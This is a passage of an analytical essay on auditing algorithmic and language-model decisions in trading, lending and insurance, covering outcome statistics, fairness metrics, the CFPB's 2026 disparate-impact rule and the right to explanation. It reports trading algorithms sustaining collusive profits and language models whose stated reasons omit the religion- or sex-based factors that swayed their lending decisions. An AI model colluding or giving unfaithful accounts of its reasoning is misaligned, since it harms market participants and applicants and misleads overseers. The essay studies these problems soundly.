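Here r is the profit just made, s′ is the next situation, α sets how fast the algorithm learns, and γ sets how much weight future profit gets. The algorithm contains no instruction to cooperate. It writes no reasons, and its table holds only numbers. Yet Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms sustained profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent".

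They identified two mechanisms. In the first, the algorithms learn to trade cautiously while the price suggests that the others are doing the same, and to trade aggressively after a price move that suggests otherwise. This makes it costly for any one of them to start trading aggressively. The second is a shared bias in learning. An algorithm tries trading aggressively, loses money by bad luck and abandons the strategy, even though it would have been profitable on average. If all the algorithms learn this way, they all end up too cautious.

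Brown (2025) rejects the study's use of the word "collusion", asking in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a serious legal objection, since the main US ban on cartels applies only where there is an agreement. But it doesn't refute the finding that profits in the simulation were above the competitive level, and other investors would bear the cost of those profits whether or not the behavior was called collusion.

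Economists often measure such conduct by comparing actual profits with two benchmarks:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{actual profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{cartel profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

If traders would earn $10 million in competition and $20 million as a perfect cartel, a profit of $17 million gives Δ = 0.7. Researchers can calculate both benchmarks in a simulation, but nobody knows them in a real market, where high profits may also come from better information. A supervisor could learn more from an experiment in which one firm's algorithm briefly trades aggressively. If the others respond by trading aggressively too and later return to caution, that would suggest the first mechanism. Under the second, they might not respond.

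Replacing these algorithms with language models would not necessarily make the collusion easier to see. Each model might write "Small order to limit price impact", and that could accurately describe why it placed the order. Informed traders in a competitive market also keep their orders small for that reason, so a supervisor would have to compare how much all the firms traded and what they earned.

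## What outcome statistics can and cannot show

A supervisor who compares the earnings of several trading firms is using outcome statistics. Lenders and insurers can produce them too, most commonly the error rate, calibration and the ratio of approval rates between groups.

### Error rates and clean records

The error rate is the share of checked decisions that were wrong:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong decisions found}}{\text{decisions checked}}$$

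Suppose the invented lender's staff check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions against its lending rules and find no errors. A system that makes occasional mistakes could also have passed. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n decisions contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a lender's staff check 3,000 decisions and find no errors, the lender can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero. If it decides a million applications a year, up to about 1,000 people a year could still get a wrong decision. To lower the bound to 0.01%, its staff would have to check 30,000 decisions without finding an error.

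The bound is much looser for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 applicants had a thin credit history, the lender knows only that its error rate for that group is probably below 5%. The calculation also assumes that the staff catch every error. If they compared the decision only with the credit report, they would miss the previous tenant's late bill, because the report contains the mistake.

### Calibration

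A model is calibrated if its estimates of risk match what happens. Among borrowers to whom it gives a 10% chance of default, about 10% should default:

$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{estimate} = p) = p$$

A lender needs calibrated estimates to set interest rates, but calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a 5% chance of default is calibrated but doesn't distinguish borrowers who are likely to default from those who aren't. A model can also be calibrated overall and wrong for each group, for instance if it gives equal numbers of men and women a 10% chance of default when the true rates are 13% for men and 7% for women.

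Even a model that is calibrated for every group can affect the groups very differently. In this example, the lender approves everyone with a 10% chance of default and refuses everyone with a 40% chance, and all the estimates are correct:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 10% chance of default | 800 | 500 |
| Applicants with a 40% chance of default | 200 | 500 |
| Default rate among those approved | 10% | 10% |
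| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Share refused among people who would have repaid | 14% (120 of 840) | 40% (300 of 750) |

The lender can truthfully report that its estimates are equally accurate for both groups, even though a reliable borrower in group B is nearly three times as likely to be refused as one in the other group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that this kind of conflict is unavoidable unless the groups have the same default rate or the model predicts perfectly. A regulator that wants statistics on fairness therefore has to choose which ones matter, even if better data become available.

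### The approval ratio

The approval ratio compares how often a lender approves two groups:

$$\text{approval ratio} = \frac{\text{approval rate of the group in question}}{\text{approval rate of the comparison group}}$$

If the lender approves 60% of group A and 48% of group B, the ratio of the approval rates is 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80. American agencies that enforce employment law have used 0.80 as a rough threshold since 1978 and generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders often use the same threshold, though it has no special status in credit law.

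The ratio of two groups' approval rates can look reassuring when both rates are high. Approval rates of 98% and 92% give a ratio of 0.94, but the second group is refused four times as often.

Small samples make the figures uncertain. With 200 applicants in each group, the 95% interval for the 12-point gap is

$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{200}} = 0.12 \pm 0.097$$

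or about 2 to 22 percentage points. The corresponding interval for the ratio runs from about 0.67 to 0.96, so the lender can't tell whether its long-run ratio is above or below 0.80. With 20,000 applicants in each group, the interval for the gap would narrow to between 11 and 13 points.

A larger sample would still not explain the gap. Suppose the 400 applicants had these debts:

| Debt-to-income ratio | Group A: approved / applied | Group B: approved / applied |
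|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 80 / 100 | 32 / 40 |
| Above 40% | 40 / 100 | 64 / 160 |
| All | 120 / 200 (60%) | 96 / 200 (48%) |

In both groups, the lender approves 80% of applicants with lower debts and 40% of those with higher debts. Group B has a lower overall approval rate because more of its applicants have high debts. Another lender could have the same overall rates because it applies a stricter debt limit to group B. A reviewer could distinguish the two lenders only by comparing the groups' approval rates at each debt level.

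Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking applicants about race, with exceptions that include mortgages, so lenders often infer it from surnames and addresses. Errors in those guesses can make a racial gap in outcomes look larger or smaller than it is.

### Refused applicants never get to repay

A lender finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Suppose it approves 8,000 of 10,000 applications, and 400 of those borrowers default. If a wrong decision means approving someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid, the lender made between 400 and 2,400 wrong decisions, or 4% to 24%. Similarly, an insurer doesn't find out whether a denial was correct if nobody appeals it.

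The missing outcomes also affect what a model can learn. If the lender refuses everyone with a bill 60 days late, its records contain no evidence of how many would have repaid. If it makes exceptions only for people with high savings, the records will make late bills look less risky than they are for everyone else.

The most reliable remedy is for the lender to approve a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If it approves 200 of the 2,000 and 30 of them default, the estimated default rate among the refused is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. The estimated share of wrong decisions then narrows to between 20% and 22%.

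The lender would have some reason to object to that way of counting errors. If it earns $400 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on a default, it loses money on any group with a default rate above 7.4%. Refusing these people was the right business decision, although about 85% of them would have repaid. The experiment cost the lender $82,000, because the 170 good loans earned $68,000 and the 30 bad ones lost $150,000. A lender could reduce that cost by testing with smaller loans, but people may repay those more reliably.

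Cheaper methods require more assumptions. A credit bureau may be able to show how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those who found credit elsewhere were probably the better risks, and their loans may have had different terms. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the difference between strict and lenient decision-makers. If a lender assigns files to its officers at random, the lenient officers' borrowers show what happens to some of the people a strict officer would refuse.

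A language model that gives different answers on different runs could provide similar evidence by accident. If the lender acts on a single run, chance decides some borderline cases, and the lender can use the repayment records of those approved to estimate how similar refused applicants would have repaid. This evidence doesn't cover applicants whom the model refuses on every run.

Lenders use statistical methods known as reject inference to estimate, from the behaviour of approved applicants, how refused applicants would have behaved. Hand and Henley concluded in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993) that these methods can't be reliable without extra information or assumptions about the people refused. A more capable model doesn't solve this problem, because the lender can't observe how someone would have repaid a loan she never received.

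### Equal totals, different people

Two models can have identical statistics and refuse different people. In this example, models X and Y each decide the same 10,000 applications:

| | Y approves | Y refuses |
|---|---|---|
| X approves | 7,200 | 800 |
| X refuses | 800 | 1,200 |

Each model refuses 2,000 people, but only 1,200 of them are the same people, so each refuses 800 whom the other approves. Suppose 320 of the 7,200 people both models approve would default, as would 80 in each group of 800. Each model would then have 400 defaults among its 8,000 approvals, a rate of 5%. Their approval rates for men and women could be equal as well.

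For 1,600 applicants, the decision therefore depends on which model the lender happens to use. A different sample of training data or a small change in the prompt could have given the lender X instead of Y, and the lender may not know that the other model exists. It could not detect the disagreement from the totals, but it could measure it by running both models on the same files.

Different models can predict the same outcomes about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) measured the effect on a dataset about reoffending by American defendants. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44%, the prediction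 changed under at least one model within that margin.

In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that developers can choose among equally accurate models for other desirable properties, such as smaller gaps between groups. If model Y has the same default rate as model X but approves group B more often, the lender can't defend X by claiming that accuracy required the larger gap.

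### When the population or the model changes

Outcome statistics describe past applicants and the system that handled them. Suppose 80% of a lender's borrowers have steady jobs and default at a rate of 4%, while 20% have irregular work and default at a rate of 9%. The overall rate is

$$0.80 \times 4\% + 0.20 \times 9\% = 5\%$$

If irregular workers become half of the borrowers, the overall rate rises to 6.5%, although neither group has become riskier. The overall rate could also stay at 5% while both groups became riskier, if their rates rose to 4.5% and 14.5% and irregular workers fell to 5% of borrowers. A supervisor who watched only the overall rate would miss the deterioration in both groups.

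Defaults also take months or years to appear, whereas a provider can replace a language model within weeks. A lender that switched from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 when it came out, about two months later, would have had almost no repayment data on the loans it decided with Astra. The 0.1% bound from its 3,000 decisions without an error would apply only to the old model.

The lender can compare the two versions immediately by running both on the same old applications. It should count every changed decision as well as the totals. If, out of 10,000 applicants, the new version refuses 300 whom the old one approved and approves 300 whom the old one refused, the refusal rate stays the same but 600 people get a different result. Staff can then review those 600 files, which are more informative than a random sample of the other 9,400.

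### Why the CFPB removed the effects test

For decades, a gap in approval rates could start a legal case even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Under the effects test, Regulation B's name for disparate impact, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well.

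In the table of debts above, the lender treats people with similar debts alike, so the gap alone would not prove that it treated group B differently. Under the effects test, the lender might still have had to show that using the debt ratio was necessary. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap could have undermined that defence. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that such models usually exist and that lenders should have a duty to look for them.

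The federal regulator no longer accepts this theory for credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on 22 April 2026, removed the effects test as of 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the test. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. Lenders must still give refused applicants accurate reasons.

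The CFPB's main argument rests on the law's wording. In employment and housing cases, the Supreme Court has looked for language about the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as a ban on unequal treatment only. Earlier regulators relied on congressional committee reports from 1975 and 1976. The CFPB accepts that these reports support the effects test but holds that they can't override the text.

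The CFPB is also concerned that lenders may avoid new products because they can't predict the effect on protected groups, or may adjust their policies to produce better racial balance. It argues that treating people differently to achieve such a balance raises equal protection problems under the Constitution.

Critics read the same words differently. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. Congress had that case in mind when it used the phrase in the credit law a few years later. The CFPB answers that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the choice of phrase proves little.

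*Inclusive Communities* (2015) is a harder precedent for the CFPB because in that case the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. One of the provisions the Court considered covers home lending and, like the credit law, bans discrimination without mentioning effects. The CFPB replies that this provision comes with an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit law has no such exemption. But the agency concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after passing the original provision.

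Critics also argue that some violations of the credit law must be unintentional, because its rule on punitive damages requires courts to consider how far a violation was "intentional". The CFPB answers that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, such as deliberate harm and reckless disregard. That reading is possible, but the critics still have a reasonable argument from the text as well as from history. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted that it does, one in a decision the Supreme Court later vacated, and two others have assumed so without deciding.

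### What the change means for language models

Several critics told the CFPB that disparate impact is especially important for AI models, because intentional discrimination is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that the law still covers proxies and pretexts, and that disparate-impact liability could burden developers whose models might expand access to credit.

The proxy rule doesn't cover many of the cases that worried the critics. A lender that didn't know its model preferred formal, proficient English, as Arcuschin and colleagues found two Gemma models did, would not have designed anything to harm immigrants. Under the old commentary, it might have had to justify the preference, but on the CFPB's reading it no longer has to. If the lender discovered the preference and kept the model because of its effect on immigrants, it could still be liable.

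The sentence that changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision was about religion, which is itself a protected characteristic. An applicant could argue that the lender's system treated her differently because of religion, although a court would have to decide how rules about a lender's intentions apply to a model's preference that nobody chose. A comparison of two applications that differ only in that sentence would be better evidence of unequal treatment than an overall approval ratio.

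Approval rates still have some value as evidence. Industry groups asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone can't establish unequal treatment, but it declined and left the matter to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the agency will stop using disparate-impact analyses under the credit law. A lender therefore has less reason to fear a federal inquiry based on its approval rates, but a court could still consider them.

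### The lawsuits

Two groups of plaintiffs have asked federal courts to overturn the rule. Two fair-lending nonprofits and two companies filed the first case in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* reports that one of the companies, SolasAI, sells software for finding bias in credit models. SolasAI therefore has a commercial interest in the effects test as well as expertise. Besides their argument about the text, the plaintiffs object to the 32-day comment period and the CFPB's analysis of costs and benefits.

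The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. The judge set deadlines for written arguments through 12 January 2027. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The National Consumer Law Center represents the plaintiffs, so its published criticism of the rule also comes from a party's lawyers.

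Private plaintiffs don't have to wait for either case. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that a refused borrower can sue under the credit law and argue that it still allows disparate-impact claims. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts need not defer to the CFPB's interpretation.

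### Housing and state law

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home loans, including, as NCLC notes, loans to improve or repair a home. The invented applicant might therefore have a claim if her personal loan was for a new roof, but not if it was for a car. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulations, a change that would leave the courts to develop the standards, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). The repeal could not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Act allows such claims.

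For car loans, credit cards and most personal loans, the remaining protection comes mainly from the states. Greenberg Traurig reports that courts and enforcement agencies in New York and Illinois have interpreted their fair lending laws to permit disparate-impact claims. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. A national lender therefore still needs approval rates by group, and an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups could still matter in some of its markets.

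### Colorado's tests for insurers

Colorado, by contrast, passed a law in 2021, SB 21-169, that forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability and other characteristics. Whether or not the insurer intends to discriminate, the use is unfair if it correlates with a protected characteristic and causes a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds a reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs.

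In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance published a draft regulation that turned this standard into a statistical test for life insurers. The insurer would estimate applicants' race or ethnicity from their names and addresses, then check whether it declined Black, Hispanic or Asian applicants at a different rate from white applicants. If the difference was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which data contributed to it. The draft included a similar test for premiums.

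On raw approval rates, the 12-point gap in the earlier example would lead to further investigation, because its interval of 2 to 22 points excludes zero and the gap is larger than five points. An insurer with the same approval rates but only 50 applicants in each group would have an interval from about −7 to 31 points and could stop after the first check. A small insurer could therefore pass because it had too little data, unless the regulator combined several years of applications.

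Colorado extended its separate governance rules from life insurance to car and health insurance in October 2025, but had not yet adopted the draft test. The law is also limited by its focus on outside data. An insurer whose language model reads only the application and medical records might argue that the law doesn't apply, even if its approval rates differ by race as much as those of an insurer that buys consumer data.

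## The argument over replacing explanation with outcome statistics

Colorado's draft test would have insurers compare approval rates first and look for causes only if the rates differed too much. A more radical scheme would give refused applicants no reasons for their individual cases. A lender would instead publish its error rates, default rates and approval rates by group, and an independent body would check them. Few writers defend exactly this scheme for loans or insurance claims, but several have made arguments that support it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe critics of individual explanations who would instead assess a model's effects on society, or have independent institutions establish that it is safe, as they do with medicines.

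### The comparison with medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. In his view, careful testing justifies such treatments. A hospital that chose a less accurate system because its staff could understand it would miss illnesses that the more accurate one would have caught.

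Theories can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved it. A loan officer's theory about why people with new jobs default might be equally plausible but false, and a supervisor could discover the error from repayment records but not from the officer's rationales alone.

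London's argument is convincing on whether a lender should use a model at all. Huang and Grote call this the question of justification and agree that it depends largely on the model's track record, which experts have to establish because ordinary applicants can't.

The analogy is much weaker as a defence of the one-line refusal. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still tell a patient that he is giving it to her for a headache, and she can correct him if she doesn't have one. The refused applicant isn't given the equivalent of that diagnosis. She needs to know that the language model responded to a late bill, so that she can point out that the bill isn't hers, but she doesn't need to know how the model turns a loan file into a decision.

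Patients can also refuse a treatment or ask for another opinion. The applicant never agreed to the lender's method and usually can't ask for a different one, while an insurance claimant has already paid for the policy. A defender of the analogy could propose letting people choose between a quick decision without reasons and a slower one with them. That would answer the objection about consent, but the ability to contest the decision matters more here, and an applicant who chose the quick decision still couldn't discover the previous tenant's bill.

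A doctor and patient both want the patient to recover and can usually see whether she does, whereas a lender seldom learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Under London's proposal, regulators would also limit each system to specific tasks on which its developers had proved it, test it against current practice in trials, and keep checking it afterwards. A bank that rents a general-purpose language model and cites its overall accuracy meets none of these conditions.

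A medical case shows how a track record can mislead even experts. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The data correctly showed that they died less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved them. But if a hospital had used the ranking to send them home, some would have died. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the ranking accurately forecast who dies under standard care, and that a model should be used only for questions that can be answered from its data. That is fair, but someone has to notice that this is a different question from who can safely go home. In this case people noticed because they could see what the model had learned about asthma.

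### Human reasons are unreliable too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using common ideas about what a sensible cause would be, with little access to the actual one. The language models that Geng and colleagues tested did something similar when they named factors that usually matter in lending without access to the scoring model's weights.

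American credit law has required accurate reasons from human lenders for decades, and it let examiners check those reasons by comparing files. Huang and Grote report a common complaint that demanding true reasons from a model is a "double standard", and the demand may seem unfair if loan officers are no better than shoppers at giving them. But a lender that wants to replace its model's reasons with statistics is asking for a lower standard than its loan officers had to meet.

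The psychological findings are also consistent with people sometimes giving their true reasons. An officer who refuses everyone above a written debt limit can correctly state why she refused an applicant without any special insight into her own mind, because she followed a rule that anyone can look up. Nisbett and Wilson undermine trust in reasons that nobody has checked, whether a person or a model gives them. A model's reasons are easier to check because a lender can remove the late bill from a file and run the model again, whereas an officer would remember the original file.

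### Whether algorithms are easier to test

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2019) builds a legal argument on this difference. It treats the regulation of discrimination as mainly a problem of finding out what produced a gap between groups. When a human lender refuses someone, a court has to infer the lender's motives from ambiguous evidence. With an algorithm, the court can examine the choices people made in building it, such as which outcome it predicts, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learned from. The court can also change an applicant's details and run the algorithm again. Kleinberg and colleagues don't think algorithms are objective, since the data may reflect past discrimination, and they see the humans who build the system as its main weakness.

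Later experiments with language models support them on the value of testing. Arcuschin and colleagues used paired applications and found preferences about religion and sex that the models' written reasons seldom mentioned. No examiner could have tested one loan officer on 2,500 such pairs. When the aim is to deter discrimination, a lender's stated rationales are therefore much weaker evidence than a well-designed test.

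But a paired test identifies a fact on which the decision depended, which makes it an explanation in the sense Wachter and colleagues proposed, not an outcome statistic. A lender that publishes approval rates but won't let anyone run its model can't rely on this argument.

The argument is weakened further when the lender rents the model. The provider chose the training data and the goals of training, so a court that examined the lender's records would find only the instructions, the lending rules and the tests. An examiner could also test a newer version of the model than the one that refused the applicant.

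Equal results for groups can also hide unequal treatment of one person. Huang and Grote give the example of a non-white woman whose job application is rejected by a model. The model would still reject her if she were a white woman or a non-white man, but would interview her if she were a white man. Separate statistics by race and by sex could miss this, and so could a test that changed one characteristic at a time.

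### What an explanation can't prove

Defenders of statistics can also point out that explanations often fail to serve their purpose. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examined three common explanation methods: counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which looks for facts that nearly always produce the same decision in similar files. Each method can reveal something that conflicts with common sense, such as a tiny change that reverses a refusal. The paper proves that even if common sense is right, the conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case.

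A version of one of their examples makes this clear. Suppose applicants differ only in a rating x between 0 and 1, the true chance that someone repays equals x, and the lender's policy is to approve anyone whose chance is above 50%. For ratings below 0.5, its faulty model estimates the chance as 2x:

| Rating | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
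| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

A true counterfactual explanation for the first applicant would be that a rating of 0.26 would have got her the loan. She could rightly object that so small a difference can't justify opposite decisions. But the mistake was approving the other applicant, so it gives her no grounds for overturning her refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision by the lender's own standards. The evidence can show that correcting a wrong fact would change the result, that considering a relevant fact the lender ignored would change it, or that equally good models disagree about the applicant. They don't conclude that lenders should give people less information.

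Disagreement between models is a statistic about one person, which makes it the most interesting of these for the replacement argument. Suppose a lender could have chosen any of 100 models with equal support from the data, and a share q of them would refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, the models that give the other one are wrong, so for a model picked at random

$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \ge \min(q,\, 1-q)$$

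If 70 models refuse a loan applicant and 30 approve her, the lender's model has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. "Wrong" means that its decision differs from the one that her true chance of repaying, given the facts in the file, would support.

The statistic fails the hypothetical applicant on that last condition. All 100 models would attribute the previous tenant's late bill to her, and if they all refused her, the formula would give a minimum chance of error of zero. Even a 30% chance of error may not get her the loan. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to reverse the decision, and 30% looks more like enough for a review.

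An applicant can't prove that a fact is wrong unless she knows which facts the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let applicants see their data, submit new evidence and test a limited number of changed inputs on the model. Huang and Grote reach a similar view using the invented case of Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because her bank recorded or calculated her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to give a threshold that she already meets, so asking her to check the record works better. An applicant like her would also learn more from a copy of her file than from most rationales. That is a criticism of bad explanations, but hardly an argument for replacing them with an error rate.

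### The right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to identify weak teachers, and some teachers lost their jobs because of scores that nobody could explain to them. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) cites a mathematics teacher who asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain. Her colleagues needed to know what they had done badly or whether the model had made a mistake, and accurate statistics about the model would not have shown them either.

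Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to represent their interests to those with power over them, plan their lives around the rules and get mistakes corrected. The need is greatest in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private companies that control something important enough. An applicant who can't get a mortgage elsewhere is in that position, while a bank that trades with another bank usually isn't.

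This directly covers two of the four purposes, contesting errors and finding recourse. A default rate of 5% gives the applicant no way to do either. But Vredenburgh asks for a general account of the rules and of what causes decisions across the population, with free experts to help people use it. A lender with a published debt limit could provide much of that without explaining each case separately, as long as applicants could also check their own records. A lender whose language model has no fixed rule would first have to test the model to find out how it decides.

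Karlan and Kugelberg reply in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. According to Huang and Grote, some critics argue that the right would demand more openness than public policy, service industries or even good scientific practice normally provide. Others doubt that ordinary people can use an algorithmic explanation, arguing that understanding one takes statistical training and knowledge of the field.

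Both objections have some force against a page of SHAP values but little against "bill 60 days late at your current address", which anyone can understand and which American lenders already have to provide in some form if the bill was a principal reason. Huang and Grote want people to have more detailed access, querying a model several times with help from a case worker. They accept that this would cost money, expose business secrets and help well-advised applicants game the system. They reply that the critics' alternatives, certification and social statistics, also have a drawback, because they leave the affected person with nothing they can do.

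### Judging the basis of a decision

An explanation can also matter to people who have no stake in the case. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that the main legal purpose of explanations is to let someone judge whether the basis of a decision is acceptable. A lender might have the same 5% default rate whether it relies on applicants' debts, the age of their cars or their religion, so a supervisor who sees only that rate can't object to the use of religion.

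Selbst and Barocas also show that disclosing a reason may do little to help people judge a decision. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules are clear but rest on connections that make no sense to people. If a refusal letter gives the age of the applicant's car as the reason, for example, she knows what counted against her but may have no idea whether it should have. People can easily recognise an outrageous reason or an obviously good one. They are much worse at judging patterns that are merely strange, and the ability to find such patterns is one of the main attractions of machine learning.

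Repayment records can show whether people with old cars default more often, and whether this holds among people with equal incomes, but not whether it is fair to consider the car in a lending decision. Selbst and Barocas recommend looking at how developers built the model, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A lender that rents a language model can document only its own part, such as why it chose the model and what it tested. That record would still help a supervisor assign responsibility, which approval rates and refusal letters don't do well.

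### Group frequencies and one person

Suppose a rodeo has 1,000 spectators but sold only 499 tickets. The organiser picks one spectator at random and sues her for the price of admission. The chance that she didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. Yet most people think she should win. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced this puzzle in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), and philosophers of law have disagreed since about what the statistic lacks.

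In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), Enoch, Spectre and Fisher suggest that statistical evidence lacks sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the spectator had paid, the ticket seller might have remembered her, but the figures for the crowd would be the same. A model's accuracy has the same weakness when it is used to justify a single refusal. The lender's model may be right 95% of the time, but that figure is the same whether the late bill belongs to the applicant or to the previous tenant.

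High accuracy can also be of little use to the person a decision affects. Suppose an insurer uses a model to screen 1,000 claims, 50 of them fraudulent. The model flags 45 of the fraudulent claims and 45 honest ones. It is right about 950 claims, or 95%, but half of the people it flags are honest.

Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence depends on generalisations, and that courts trust an eyewitness partly because eyewitnesses are often right. His defence of statistical evidence works fairly well for lending, because the lender is making a forecast rather than an accusation, and any forecast of default must use other people's records. If the lender has correct facts about the applicant and uses acceptable factors, she can't complain merely because it relied on frequencies.

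Replacing explanation with outcome statistics works less well for claims, which depend on what has already happened, such as whether a claimant lied or whether the patient with the broken hip walked 60 feet without help. An insurer that denied the hip patient's claim because most people his age can walk that far by the third week would be ignoring his medical record.

Statistics about someone's own conduct differ because they are evidence about that individual, as the invented trading agent's 400 cancelled bids are. If the agent had been trying to buy, it would probably have bought more than 0.3% of the contracts it bid for, so the figure is sensitive to its intent, unlike an industry average for cancelled orders. The problem of statistical evidence is therefore less serious in trading than it first appears.

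An explanation can help someone show that a general pattern doesn't fit him. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, for whom a 95% accurate model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. To argue that he is probably among the 5% the model gets wrong, he has to learn that the prediction depended on his diet. He also has to know some medicine, which is why Huang and Grote want people to have expert help.

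### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects the choice between unreliable explanations and none. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation added afterwards can't always match the opaque model it describes. If it did, the firm could use the explanation as a simpler replacement for the model. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as accurately as a commercial system whose workings were secret. She doubts that predictions from organised data, such as income and months in a job, usually require a more complicated model.

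Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share her low opinion of added explanations, which they call "fool's gold". But they warn that a readable model can be less accurate, and they want decision-makers to acknowledge that trade-off openly. London would add that lost accuracy in medicine leads to deaths. In lending, it costs money and produces more wrong decisions. These harms are serious, but they are easier to measure and to weigh against the benefit of giving applicants reasons they can check. The lender can run a readable scorecard alongside its existing model and compare the results.

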